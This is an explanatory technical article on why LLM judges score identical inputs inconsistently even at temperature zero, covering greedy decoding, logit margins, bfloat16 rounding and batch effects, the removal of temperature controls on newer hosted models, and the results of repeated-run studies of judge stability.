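# Why LLM judges score long inputs inconsistently at temperature zero, and what averaging repeated runs costs

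## What an LLM judge does and what temperature zero controls

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, for example by grading an answer or picking the better of two summaries. Researchers and companies use LLM judges where human graders would be too slow or too expensive. Their verdicts can determine which model tops a benchmark or whether a system passes a safety check. Most judges run on a provider's servers, and users have found that the same judge can give the same text a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. A common conjecture is that long inputs make this worse because the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs the parts of a text against one another) becomes uncertain. The usual remedy is to run the judge several times and average the scores, which multiplies the cost.

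### From a text to a verdict

An LLM judge receives a single string of text containing the instructions, usually a rubric that defines each grade, and the text to be judged. Many prompts also include a reference answer or the source document. In the pointwise format, the judge receives one text and returns a score on a scale or a label such as pass or fail. In the pairwise format, it receives two texts and picks the better one, typically by answering "A" or "B". Pairwise judging removes the need to define what a score of 7 means, but someone has to choose which text comes first.

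*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) used a pointwise judge. Twenty models answered questions about companies' annual reports, and the judge compared each answer with a reference answer that people had written and checked. For the question about key financial metrics, an answer could pass only if it contained at least 60% of the metrics in the reference answer, along with headline figures such as revenue and net income. Spörer tightened the rubric this way to reduce borderline judgments, but no threshold eliminates them. If the reference lists ten metrics and the answer has six, the verdict may depend on whether the judge counts "adjusted operating profit" as operating profit.

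An LLM judge writes tokens (words, pieces of words or numerals) one after another, and each new token depends on the input and on everything the model has written so far. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) point out in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* that a label or a numeric score comes from this same next-token prediction. When several labels are plausible for an item, a small shift in the probabilities can therefore change the result. Some judges write out their reasoning before the score, and a different word early in the reasoning can then lead to a different argument and a different score.

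### Temperature, greedy decoding and the margin

At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With temperature T, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A high temperature evens them out, and a low one concentrates them on the top token. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats zero as an instruction to skip the draw and take the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding.

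Suppose a judge is about to write a score and only "7" and "8" are in contention, with logits of 12.41 and 12.39. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, here 0.02. With two candidates, the formula for the leading token's probability simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−margin / T)), which depends only on the ratio of margin to temperature. Now suppose that on a second run the logit for "7" falls by 0.015 to 12.395 and the logit for "8" rises by 0.015 to 12.405.

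| Temperature | Chance of "7", first run | Chance of "7", after the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| 0.01 | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1 the nudge hardly matters, because the judge picks 7 or 8 with nearly equal probability either way. At temperature zero, greedy decoding removes this randomness, but the same nudge changes the score from 7 to 8, so a tiny difference in the logits becomes a whole point on the scale. If the margin had been 2 instead of 0.02, the nudge would not have changed the score.

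Repeatability at temperature zero depends on the margin between the top two tokens' logits at each step and on how far the logits move between runs. They move slightly because servers round their arithmetic, and the rounding can vary with the other requests in the same batch. If long inputs make greedy verdicts less repeatable, they must narrow the margins, make the logits move more, or give the judge more steps at which a small change can alter which token it picks.

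### What counts as a long input

There is no fixed token count above which an input is long, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* recommends special prompting above roughly 10,000 tokens, and gives multi-chapter documents and long threads as examples. Inputs to judges can easily exceed that. Spörer's 495 annual reports average about 168,000 tokens each, or 83 million in total, and the longest has more than 700 pages. A judge checking a summary against such a report may need all of it. Transcripts of AI agents at work also get long, because they record every step and every tool result.

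Price and capacity used to keep many of these texts out of a single request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company began accepting inputs of up to a million tokens at standard pricing on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026; in February it still charged extra above 200,000 tokens. The texts being judged can also be long, since Claude Opus 4.8 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response.

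The alternative is to give the judge excerpts. Spörer's judge checked answers against five retrieved passages of about 1,000 tokens each, which kept its input short even though the reports were long. But retrieval can miss the right passage, and in that study such misses accounted for 48.9% of all failures by the models under test.

### Four causes of disagreement

When a judge gives two different scores for what looks like the same task, random sampling may be the cause. At any temperature above zero, the software draws tokens at random, so some disagreement is expected. Temperature zero removes this cause by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

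Run-to-run variance without sampling occurs when a judge using greedy decoding changes its verdict on an identical request because the model computed different logits. Barrie and colleagues list this nondeterminism in the model's computation separately from sampling and note that it matters most for borderline cases.

Sensitivity to wording or order is a separate problem because the input changes, as when someone rephrases the rubric or swaps texts A and B. A judge could give the same verdict every time on each version of the prompt and still give different verdicts between versions. Barrie and colleagues measure this separately from repetition. They ran one fixed prompt 30 times on up to 500 items per task, and in another test compared paraphrases of the prompt. Their repeated-run measure still combines variation from sampling with numerical variation, and an experimenter has to turn sampling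 off to separate the two.

Finally, the provider may have changed the model. Many services offer a model under an undated name, and the version behind that name can change from one week to the next. Spörer ran two versions of DeepSeek's chat model through one such name, and the answers differed in 1,527 of 2,967 cases. Spörer could not verify from the provider's logs which version answered in either run. Temperature was also at the provider's default, so sampling alone would have changed some of the answers, and the results don't show how many of the differences came from each cause.

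The judge's version can also change during a study. Spörer graded sixteen models with Claude Opus 4.6 and the last four with Claude Opus 4.8. Independent judges regraded a sample of 100 items and agreed with the original verdicts in 89% to 94% of cases. This supports the choice of judge, but it doesn't measure whether either judge would give the same verdicts if run again.

### The disappearance of the temperature setting

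For years the standard advice for getting repeatable verdicts was to set the temperature to zero, but users can no longer do this on many of the newest models.

OpenAI removed the temperature setting from its main line of models with GPT-5 in 2025. According to OpenAI, requests to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano that include a temperature raise an error. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who had tried 0.1 on GPT-5 nano posted the error message, which gives 1 as the only supported value. The temperature is therefore fixed at a value that does not reduce the randomness of sampling. GPT-5.2 accepts the setting again, but only with reasoning effort "none", where the model answers without first generating reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the same rule applies to the GPT-6 models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none"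 level, so users cannot set their temperature. The level is still available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The same restriction covers log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave its candidate tokens. At temperature 1, the difference between the top two log probabilities equals the margin, so a user who can see them can tell a close call from a clear one after a single run. Without them, the main way to tell is to repeat the run.

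Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, including Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Its migration guide tells users who had relied on temperature zero that it "never guaranteed identical outputs". Anthropic extended the restriction to Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 and removed the parameter from its Python library in August. Users can still set the temperature on older models, but only until Anthropic retires them. It retired Claude Opus 4 in June and Opus 4.1 in August, and requests to them now fail. The restriction also affects Spörer's study, which ran its Opus 4.6 judge at temperature zero. The Opus 4.8 judge had the same prompt and decision rules but could not have run at that temperature.

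OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models, ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error, so a user who asks for zero gets the default without warning. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined a safety grader that had similarly been running at a default of 1.0 because its code never set a temperature.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 rejects a temperature of zero, so Spörer's software left the parameter out. But the model's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it privately with greedy decoding. Users can't do this with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

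Compulsory reasoning makes variation even harder to control. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that users cannot switch off the model's thinking. Even a one-word verdict may then follow hundreds of reasoning tokens, and a change in any of them can alter the rest of the argument. On such models, a user can lower the reasoning effort and require a short, fixed output format, which reduces variation but does not eliminate it. Users can often get only greedy-like behaviour, and an experiment at true temperature zero has to use an older model, a smaller one or one with public weights.

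### Measures of instability

Averages over a whole test set can conceal how unstable single items are, so useful measures of a judge's consistency start with single items. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task of writing software test cases, because they could not set its temperature. The share of valid tests stayed close to 96% on every run, but only 33 of the 43 requirements got the same number of valid tests each time.

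If a judge scores one text ten times and gives seven 7s and three 8s, the mean is 7.3. The standard deviation per item is the typical distance of a run from the item's mean. It is calculated by adding up the squared distances, dividing by the number of runs minus one, and taking the square root. Here that gives √(2.1 / 9), or 0.48 points. The standard deviation suits numeric scores because it reflects how far apart they are. If the three 8s had been 2s, it would have been 2.4 points.

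Exact agreement over N runs is stricter. It is the share of items that get the same verdict in all N runs. This share falls as N grows, so a judge tested twice per item will look far steadier than the same judge tested ten times. If each run has a 70% chance of returning a 7 and a 30% chance of returning an 8, two runs agree 58% of the time, while ten runs all agree less than 3% of the time.

Barrie and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It is 1 when all runs agree and near 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The correction matters when almost every item gets the same label, because even a judge that guesses will then have high raw agreement.

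The flip rate measures how often repeated verdicts on one item disagree, and studies compute it in two ways. The pairwise rate is the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. If ten runs give seven 7s and three 8s, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the rate is 47%. The majority rate is the share of runs that differ from the majority score, which is 30% in this example. Neither rate reflects how far apart the scores are, so a split between 7 and 2 gives the same figures as a split between 7 and 8. When only one run differs from the rest, the pairwise rate is exactly double the majority rate for any number of runs, so a judge with a pairwise rate of 20% may be just as stable as one with a majority rate of 10%.

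## Repeated runs of closed judges at temperature zero

The simplest test of a hosted judge is to send it the same request several times at temperature zero and compare the verdicts. Klishevich, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring Determinism in Large Language Models for Software Code Review*, where four models each assessed 70 changes to Java programs five times. All four models' assessments varied between runs, some more than others. Larger experiments in 2026 confirmed that hosted judges can change their verdicts at temperature zero, but the share of items affected ranged from almost none to about nine in ten. Much of that range comes from differences in what the judges had to decide and how finely they had to score it.

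### Ten runs of four judges

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as the principal judge, along with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four ran on Google's cloud platform at temperature zero, and the platform reported the same version of each judge throughout.

The judges assessed ten candidate models on three benchmarks. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares a candidate's answer with a fixed answer from an older GPT-4 model and returns "A", "B" or "tie". On MT-Bench, it scores a single answer from 1 to 10. Ayyagari stored one set of answers from each candidate, so a judge received exactly the same text on every run. Each judge assessed every item ten times, except for Sonnet 4.6 on AlpacaEval 2, which Ayyagari cut short to limit spending.

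Ayyagari reports the pairwise flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that disagree, and counts a change from a win to a tie as a disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate averaged 4.9% over the 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 5.3% over the 8,050 on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, Gemini returned the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. On AlpacaEval, the verdict differed between runs in 13.5% of comparisons, with nearly the same rate of disagreement among them.

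A pairwise disagreement rate of 40% means the wavering was more than an occasional glitch. If nine runs agree and one dissents, the rate is only 20%, and an even split between two verdicts gives 56%. Only 26% of Gemini's wavering comparisons on Arena-Hard had a single dissenting run, and half of them split 7–3 or closer. So for roughly one comparison in sixteen, at least three of the ten runs contradict any single run's verdict, and running the judge again would often reverse it.

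Small changes in the logits would produce this concentration if they altered the verdict only when the margin was narrow. But Ayyagari could not see the logits and had to infer from inconsistent verdicts that a comparison was close. An ambiguous prompt could produce the same pattern, and so could a changed word in the short explanation each judge wrote before its verdict. The 12.5% also depends on the number of runs, as any measure of exact agreement does.

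The four judges differed far more in how often they wavered than in how they behaved when they did.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The first two columns give the pairwise flip rate. The MT-Bench column shows how often rerunning the judge changes which of two candidates scored higher on a question, or whether they tied. It covers only the first question of each conversation, because the judges saw the follow-up questions without the earlier exchange.

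Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts across runs on only about 19 of its 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons. On those, its runs disagreed 34% of the time, slightly less than the 38% to 40% for the other three judges. A consistent judge in this experiment therefore has few comparisons on which its verdict changes between runs, but its verdicts on those comparisons are only slightly more reliable than the other judges'.

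Haiku's measured flip rate may be too low. Providers sometimes store a response and return it again when they receive the same request, and Ayyagari took no steps to prevent this. Haiku did flip occasionally, so the platform cannot have reused every response, but reusing some of them would lower the measured rate. If the platform reused responses more often for Haiku than for the Sonnet models, that would explain part of the gap between them.

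In a pilot study on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku's flip rate was 2.9%, more than twenty times its rate in the main experiment. The pilot asked it to compare Gemini 2.5 Flash directly with the smaller Flash-Lite, whereas the main experiment compared every candidate with the older GPT-4 model. Two models from one family are probably harder to tell apart. The pilot also extracted the verdict from free text, while the main experiment required a fixed format, and Ayyagari did not test the two changes separately. Either way, a judge's flip rate on one set of comparisons can't be carried over to another.

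A preference for the first or second position does not explain the flips in the same pilot, at least for that pair of models. When Ayyagari swapped the order of the two answers, Haiku's flip rate moved only from 2.86% to 2.89%, and the same candidate won overall in every run.

The inputs in this experiment were short. Ayyagari capped each candidate's answer at 2,048 tokens, and about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers reached the cap. AlpacaEval answers were shorter, at about 1,500 characters for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2,600 for the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. An AlpacaEval judge typically read a question and two answers of a few hundred tokens each.

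### Why the top of the ranking held

Although Gemini gave inconsistent verdicts on one comparison in eight, it ranked the same model first in all ten runs of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The top three and top five also contained the same models every time, and no candidate went from beating the GPT-4 reference to losing to it.

A candidate's rank depends on an average over hundreds of verdicts, in which random changes in opposite directions largely cancel. For a verdict with two possible outcomes, the variance is half the pairwise flip rate. With a flip rate of 4.94% and 500 prompts, the standard deviation of a candidate's win rate from run to run is about √(0.0494 / (2 × 500)), or 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two candidates then has a standard deviation of about one point, so candidates five points apart will almost never change places, even though some individual verdicts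 change.

Models with similar win rates do swap ranks between runs. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%. For AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 5.3% flip rate, the same calculation predicts that a gap this small will reverse in about a third of runs. It reversed in four of the ten runs with Gemini as the judge. Both models were in the middle of the ranking, so the top sets did not change.

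Near ties affected the Claude judges' top ranks more. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs, and so did Sonnet 4.6's top five. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs, because two candidates were nearly tied for fifth place and a few flips were enough to swap them. All four judges kept the same model in first place in every run.

Small gaps in these rankings were uncertain mainly because of the choice of prompts, not run-to-run variance. Ayyagari estimated how often two neighbours would keep their order if different prompts were selected. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard could not be separated with 95% confidence. A judge with no run-to-run variance would have left just as many unresolved, so adding prompts would help separate them, but repeating the judge's runs would not.

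In other benchmarks, too, averages stay steady across repeated runs while scores for single items vary. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, a GPT-5.4 judge scored 10,000 results three times with sampling switched on. No system's average moved by more than 0.4 points, but the scores for a single figure had a typical standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran its GPT-4o mini judge ten times on 200 items per task. The averages could separate strong models from weak ones, but their uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

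Someone choosing the best of ten models can therefore tolerate a 5% flip rate. The same rate matters more when each verdict has its own consequence, as when a judge grades one student or decides whether one response is safe.

### A safety grader under forced greedy decoding

A hosted service might not decode greedily at temperature zero. The provider could silently replace zero with a small positive number, and ordinary sampling would then explain the flips. Tamba's experiment with the grader in *aisev*, the open-source safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute, addresses this possibility.

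Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. At the provider's default temperature of 1.0, verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time across 20 identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduced these disagreements but didn't eliminate them. Tamba also tried setting top_k, which limits sampling to the k most probable tokens, to 1. The model should then always choose the most probable token, whatever the temperature, but one or two of the seven borderline items still changed between pass and fail.

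These results make leftover sampling an unlikely explanation, although users have to trust that the provider applies top_k as documented. They do not give a failure rate for safety evaluations in general, because Tamba looked at items near the boundary between pass and fail, where flips are most likely, and seven items are too few for a precise estimate. But a single flip under greedy decoding is enough to refute the assumption that a hosted grader always gives the same verdict on the same input.

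The figures are lower for ordinary test items. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports flip rates at temperature zero of 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. These are of the same order of magnitude as Ayyagari's rates for Gemini and the Sonnet models.

### Scores on a scale

A judge that gives a numeric score can be inconsistent in more ways than one that picks a winner. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score a company chatbot's answers to real user questions. The models scored each answer between 0 and 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, and justified the scores in writing. Lau ran each model ten times each at temperature 1 and temperature zero. Each input contained one question, one answer and the scoring instructions.

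Lowering the temperature affected the models very differently. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became clearly more consistent, and the spread for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to zero or close to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly improved, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature zero than at temperature 1. With ten runs per question, that small increase could be due to chance. The lack of a clear decrease is harder to attribute to chance, since greedy decoding should have removed all variation from sampling.

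Completeness was the least consistent criterion overall. To score it, a judge has to decide what a full answer should contain, and the rubric allows more than one view. In one answer, the chatbot explained why it could not produce a diagram. Gemini gave the answer full marks for completeness because the explanation was clear, while a GPT model gave it half marks because it offered no alternative. If two models can disagree on such a case, the margin between the probabilities of the two scores may also be narrow within a single model.

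Some of Lau's spread may come from the software that parsed the judges' output. The models occasionally departed from the required format, which caused parsing errors and led to wrong or invalid scores. Ayyagari avoided most of this problem by enforcing a fixed format and obtained valid verdicts in at least 99.8% of cases for every judge and benchmark.

The two studies' results also differ for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's experiment and one of the less steady in Lau's. The difference between picking a winner and giving a score does not alone explain this, because Haiku was also very consistent when it scored MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. The studies also differed in rubric, output format, serving platform and possibly the reuse of stored responses. The evidence therefore supports calling Haiku a stable judge only for a particular task and service.

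*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which GPT-4o mini graded 887 documents three times each at temperature zero. Employees of the clothing retailer Gap had written the documents in an experiment on working with AI. Only 53.1% of the one-page action plans, which were marked out of 22, received the same total all three times. Where the totals differed, the highest and lowest were 0.99 points apart on average. These plans were also short, with final versions averaging 454 words in one experimental group and 740 in the other.

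Farach and colleagues found unstable totals for 47% of documents over three runs, while Ayyagari found that only 12.5% of comparisons wavered over ten. Totals can be less stable because each one combines many small decisions. The rubric for the action plans awards half points for 24 features, such as whether a risk mentions a specific system, and adds two ratings from 1 to 5. If each of these 26 decisions stayed the same across runs for 97.6% of documents, and the changes were independent, all 26 would stay the same for only 53%. The total could then change for the other 47%, even though the judge was very consistent on every criterion.

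Rules that require every criterion to pass have the same effect. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, a submission passes a given level only if it passes every relevant point in the rubric, so one changed rating can change the grade. The paper measures agreement on single ratings separately from agreement on whole grades.

The instability mattered little for Farach and colleagues. They used the median of the three scores, and the two groups differed by about five points, far more than the typical change between passes. A bigger issue was that the judge scored the action plans an average of 4.2 points higher than human raters did.

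Whole-assignment totals also varied in *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026), where LLMs graded the homework of 23 machine-learning students five times. Each request covered a group of related questions, usually two to four, and included the student's text, code, results and plots. GPT-4.1, which accepts temperature zero, gave 15 students the same total every time, and the other totals varied by at most one point. GPT-4.1 mini gave 11 students the same total every time, and the others varied by up to three points.

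The GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini models in the same test required a temperature of at least 1. Each gave only 3 of the 23 students the same total on all five runs, and the largest differences were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Hajizada and colleagues argue that sampling is the likely cause, but the comparison changes the model along with the temperature, and GPT-5 also reasons before it answers. Whatever the cause, the newer models offered instructors no setting that would have made them as repeatable as GPT-4.1.

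### Judges that hardly vary

Several checks found very little variation at temperature zero. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), a frontier model classified other models' responses, for example as refusals, in five independent passes. Its verdicts differed between passes on 0.38% of responses to harmful prompts and 0.04% of responses to harmless ones. Each request contained twenty responses, so the low rates did not depend on giving the judge one item at a time. The rates exclude a further 2.7% of responses that received no valid verdict on any pass, mostly because the judge's output did not fit the required format.

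*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) compared three temperatures on the same 30 items, with five runs at each. The average standard deviation per item was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. An average of 0.07 would result if, for example, about five of the 30 items each had one run that differed by a single point and the other items' scores never varied.

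Both results are credible, but both tasks make consistent scores more likely. It is usually obvious whether a response is a refusal. The 30 items in the sycophancy check came in equal numbers from the bottom, middle and top of a seven-level scale, so they left out neighbouring levels, which would be hardest for a judge to tell apart. Even in *The Safety Operator*, disagreement was about ten times as common on harmful prompts, where partial refusals and warnings make responses harder to classify.

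The results for essay scoring are less clear-cut, as some judges were steady at temperature zero. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared scores at temperatures 0.7 and zero for 11 judges, one of which repeated its scores perfectly at zero. Sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge, so for at least one judge more than half of the variation remained at temperature zero. Greedy decoding made these judges more repeatable but barely changed their average scores.

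How stable a judge looks also depends on the measure. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam scripts four times with sampling switched on. Two runs differed by an average of only 0.58 points on a 40-point scale, less than a third of the typical difference between the model and human graders. The grading was very consistent by that measure, but many students' totals could still have changed between runs, and half a point matters to a student at the pass mark.

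### The limits of re-running a closed judge

Repeated runs measure how often verdicts change and on which items, but they reveal little about the cause because a user sees only the request and the response. Ayyagari names three possible causes from earlier work and treats them as hypotheses. Rounding can vary with batch size. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, other users' requests can affect which parts process a token. The provider may also spread requests over different kinds of hardware. A user could not tell these three causes apart, or distinguish them from an unannounced change to the serving software.

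Differences between judges are ambiguous in the same way. Sonnet 4.5 may flip more often than Haiku because its margins are narrower, because its logits move further between runs, or because the platform stored fewer of its responses. Ayyagari used one platform, which excludes differences between cloud companies, but Google may still serve the Gemini and Claude models differently. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning allowance it accepts, which is an unusual configuration. Ayyagari expects a larger allowance could make it either more or less stable.

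The temperature a study reports may not be the one the judge used. *HandsOnAid* (2026), which evaluates an offline first-aid assistant, lists temperature zero for every call to its four judges, including Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's service rejects that setting for Opus 5, and an intermediary may ignore it without returning an error. For the newest models, a reported temperature of zero is therefore weak evidence of greedy decoding unless the study also names the service that accepted the setting.

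Agreement between runs also does not show whether a verdict is right. On AlpacaEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash above Flash-Lite in all ten runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked Flash-Lite above Flash in all ten. At least one judge was therefore consistently wrong. This kind of error is judge bias, and repeating the runs will not expose it.

These experiments also can't show whether long inputs make verdicts less repeatable. Most of them used texts of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens, and Tamba varied the provider, model and sampling settings but not the text length. Some real judging tasks have much longer inputs. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 models judge entire recordings of AI agents operating computers, with up to hundreds of screenshots in one request. The inputs averaged 144,566 tokens per task, about 70 times the token limit for a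 single answer in Ayyagari's experiment.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) includes a suggestive contrast between shorter and longer texts. It used a hosted copy of DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, to mark student work at temperature zero. On 1,151 curriculum questions, 89% to 93% of the marks were identical over five runs, depending on whether the prompt included a correct solution, a false one or none. On 60 essays marked out of 20, only about 10% were identical over repeated runs, and the marks for a single essay typically varied by about three points. The study used two hosting companies for the essays and found that switching between them did not explain the variation.

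The essays were longer, but they also had a wider range of possible marks and no single correct answer. Either difference could narrow the margin between neighbouring marks, whatever the essay's length. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would need to hold the question, evidence and marking scale constant while adding text that should not affect the verdict.

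## Controlled experiments on how batching and rounding change a greedy answer

With a model whose weights are public, unlike a closed service, an experimenter can run the model on one machine, change a single thing, such as the number of requests in a batch, and compare the outputs token by token. Such experiments trace changing greedy answers to rounding. A computer rounds the result of every addition, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

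### From rounding to a different score

Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but with three digits it is stored as 1,250, and the remaining 3.4 is lost. Because each addition can round its result, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

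Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits (between two and three decimal digits). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027. In the 32-bit format FP32, which has 24 significant binary digits, both orders give the same total.

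Producing one token takes billions of additions, most of them inside long sums in matrix multiplications and attention. On a graphics processor (GPU), small programs called kernels spread this work over many cores. A large batch contains enough sums for each core to compute whole ones. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and adds up the subtotals, which can round differently from a single running total. A hosted server batches requests that arrive at about the same time, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see or control.

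Kernels do most of their arithmetic at 32 bits. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, examined the GPU instructions and found that most of the error enters when a kernel rounds its result to 16 bits for the next kernel. Adding the same numbers in a different order may change only the last digits of a 32-bit total, but if that total is close to the midpoint between two 16-bit numbers, the change can make it round to the other one. The difference then grows as it passes through dozens of layers to the logits.

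The gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers widen as the numbers get larger. From 16 to 32 they are 0.125, so a logit in that range can be 20.0 or 20.125 but nothing in between. If a judge is about to write a score and "7" and "8" both have a logit of 20.125, the software has to break the tie. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, picks the token that comes first in the vocabulary, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42*. If "7" comes before "8" in the vocabulary, the judge writes "7".

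| Change between runs | Logit of "7" | Logit of "8" | Score written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.125 | 20.125 | 7 |
| "8" rises by one step | 20.125 | 20.25 | 8 |
| "7" falls by one step | 20.0 | 20.125 | 8 |

The logits for "7" and "8" start out tied, so the smallest possible change to one of them turns the 7 into an 8. If "7" had started one step ahead, that change would only have produced a tie, and "8" would have needed a second step to win. With a logit margin of 3, it would have needed 25 steps.

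A single flip can also change the rest of the answer. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again under a load of six requests per second, with 512 tokens per answer. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

### The condition for a flip

Let m be the margin by which "7" leads "8", and let d₇ and d₈ be the changes in their logits between two runs. The "8" overtakes when

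d₈ − d₇ > m

Only the difference between the two changes matters, so the greedy choice stays the same if both logits rise by the same amount. If no logit moves by more than ε, that difference is at most 2ε, reached when one logit falls by ε and the other rises by ε. Any margin above 2ε is therefore safe. With a smaller margin, the choice can flip, but only if the changes favor the lower logit by more than the margin.

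Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Beyond Reproducibility* that models differ mainly in their margins, not in how far their logits move. They ran four open models on four kinds of processor, batched each test question with varying sets of other questions, and recorded the probability of every token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. Much of this pattern follows from softmax. A shift of 0.125 in the margin between two tokens moves a probability of 50% to 53.1%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.1%.

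The variation was about the same size for all four models and on all four processors. Fu and colleagues infer that a model's answers are less repeatable when the margin between its top two tokens is more often small or its answers are longer, rather than because its arithmetic is noisier. If this also holds for closed models, the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two Sonnet models in Ayyagari's experiment came mostly from their margins. But Fu and colleagues tested models small enough for a single GPU, and a model that runs across many GPUs has more places where the order of additions can change.

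They also suggest that a single run with token probabilities could be enough to estimate how unstable an answer is.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

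All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, in the sentence on Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The other differences appeared later. Comparing only the first 100 tokens would have made the model look perfectly repeatable.

The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is much stronger evidence than repeated runs of a closed judge, because the model and the request stayed the same and removing the dependence on the batch removed all of the variation. We can't tell from one request to one model how often such differences occur in general.

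Thinking Machines Lab found that the result for a single row changed when a GPU multiplied it as part of a matrix with 2,048 rows instead of on its own. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave results that matched to the last bit. The company disputes an older explanation that attributes the variation to timing. In that explanation, which Yuan and colleagues give, GPU cores work in parallel and each adds its subtotal as soon as it finishes, so the scheduling of threads determines the order of the additions. Some GPU programs do add numbers in order of arrival, but the kernels that compute a language model's output normally do not.

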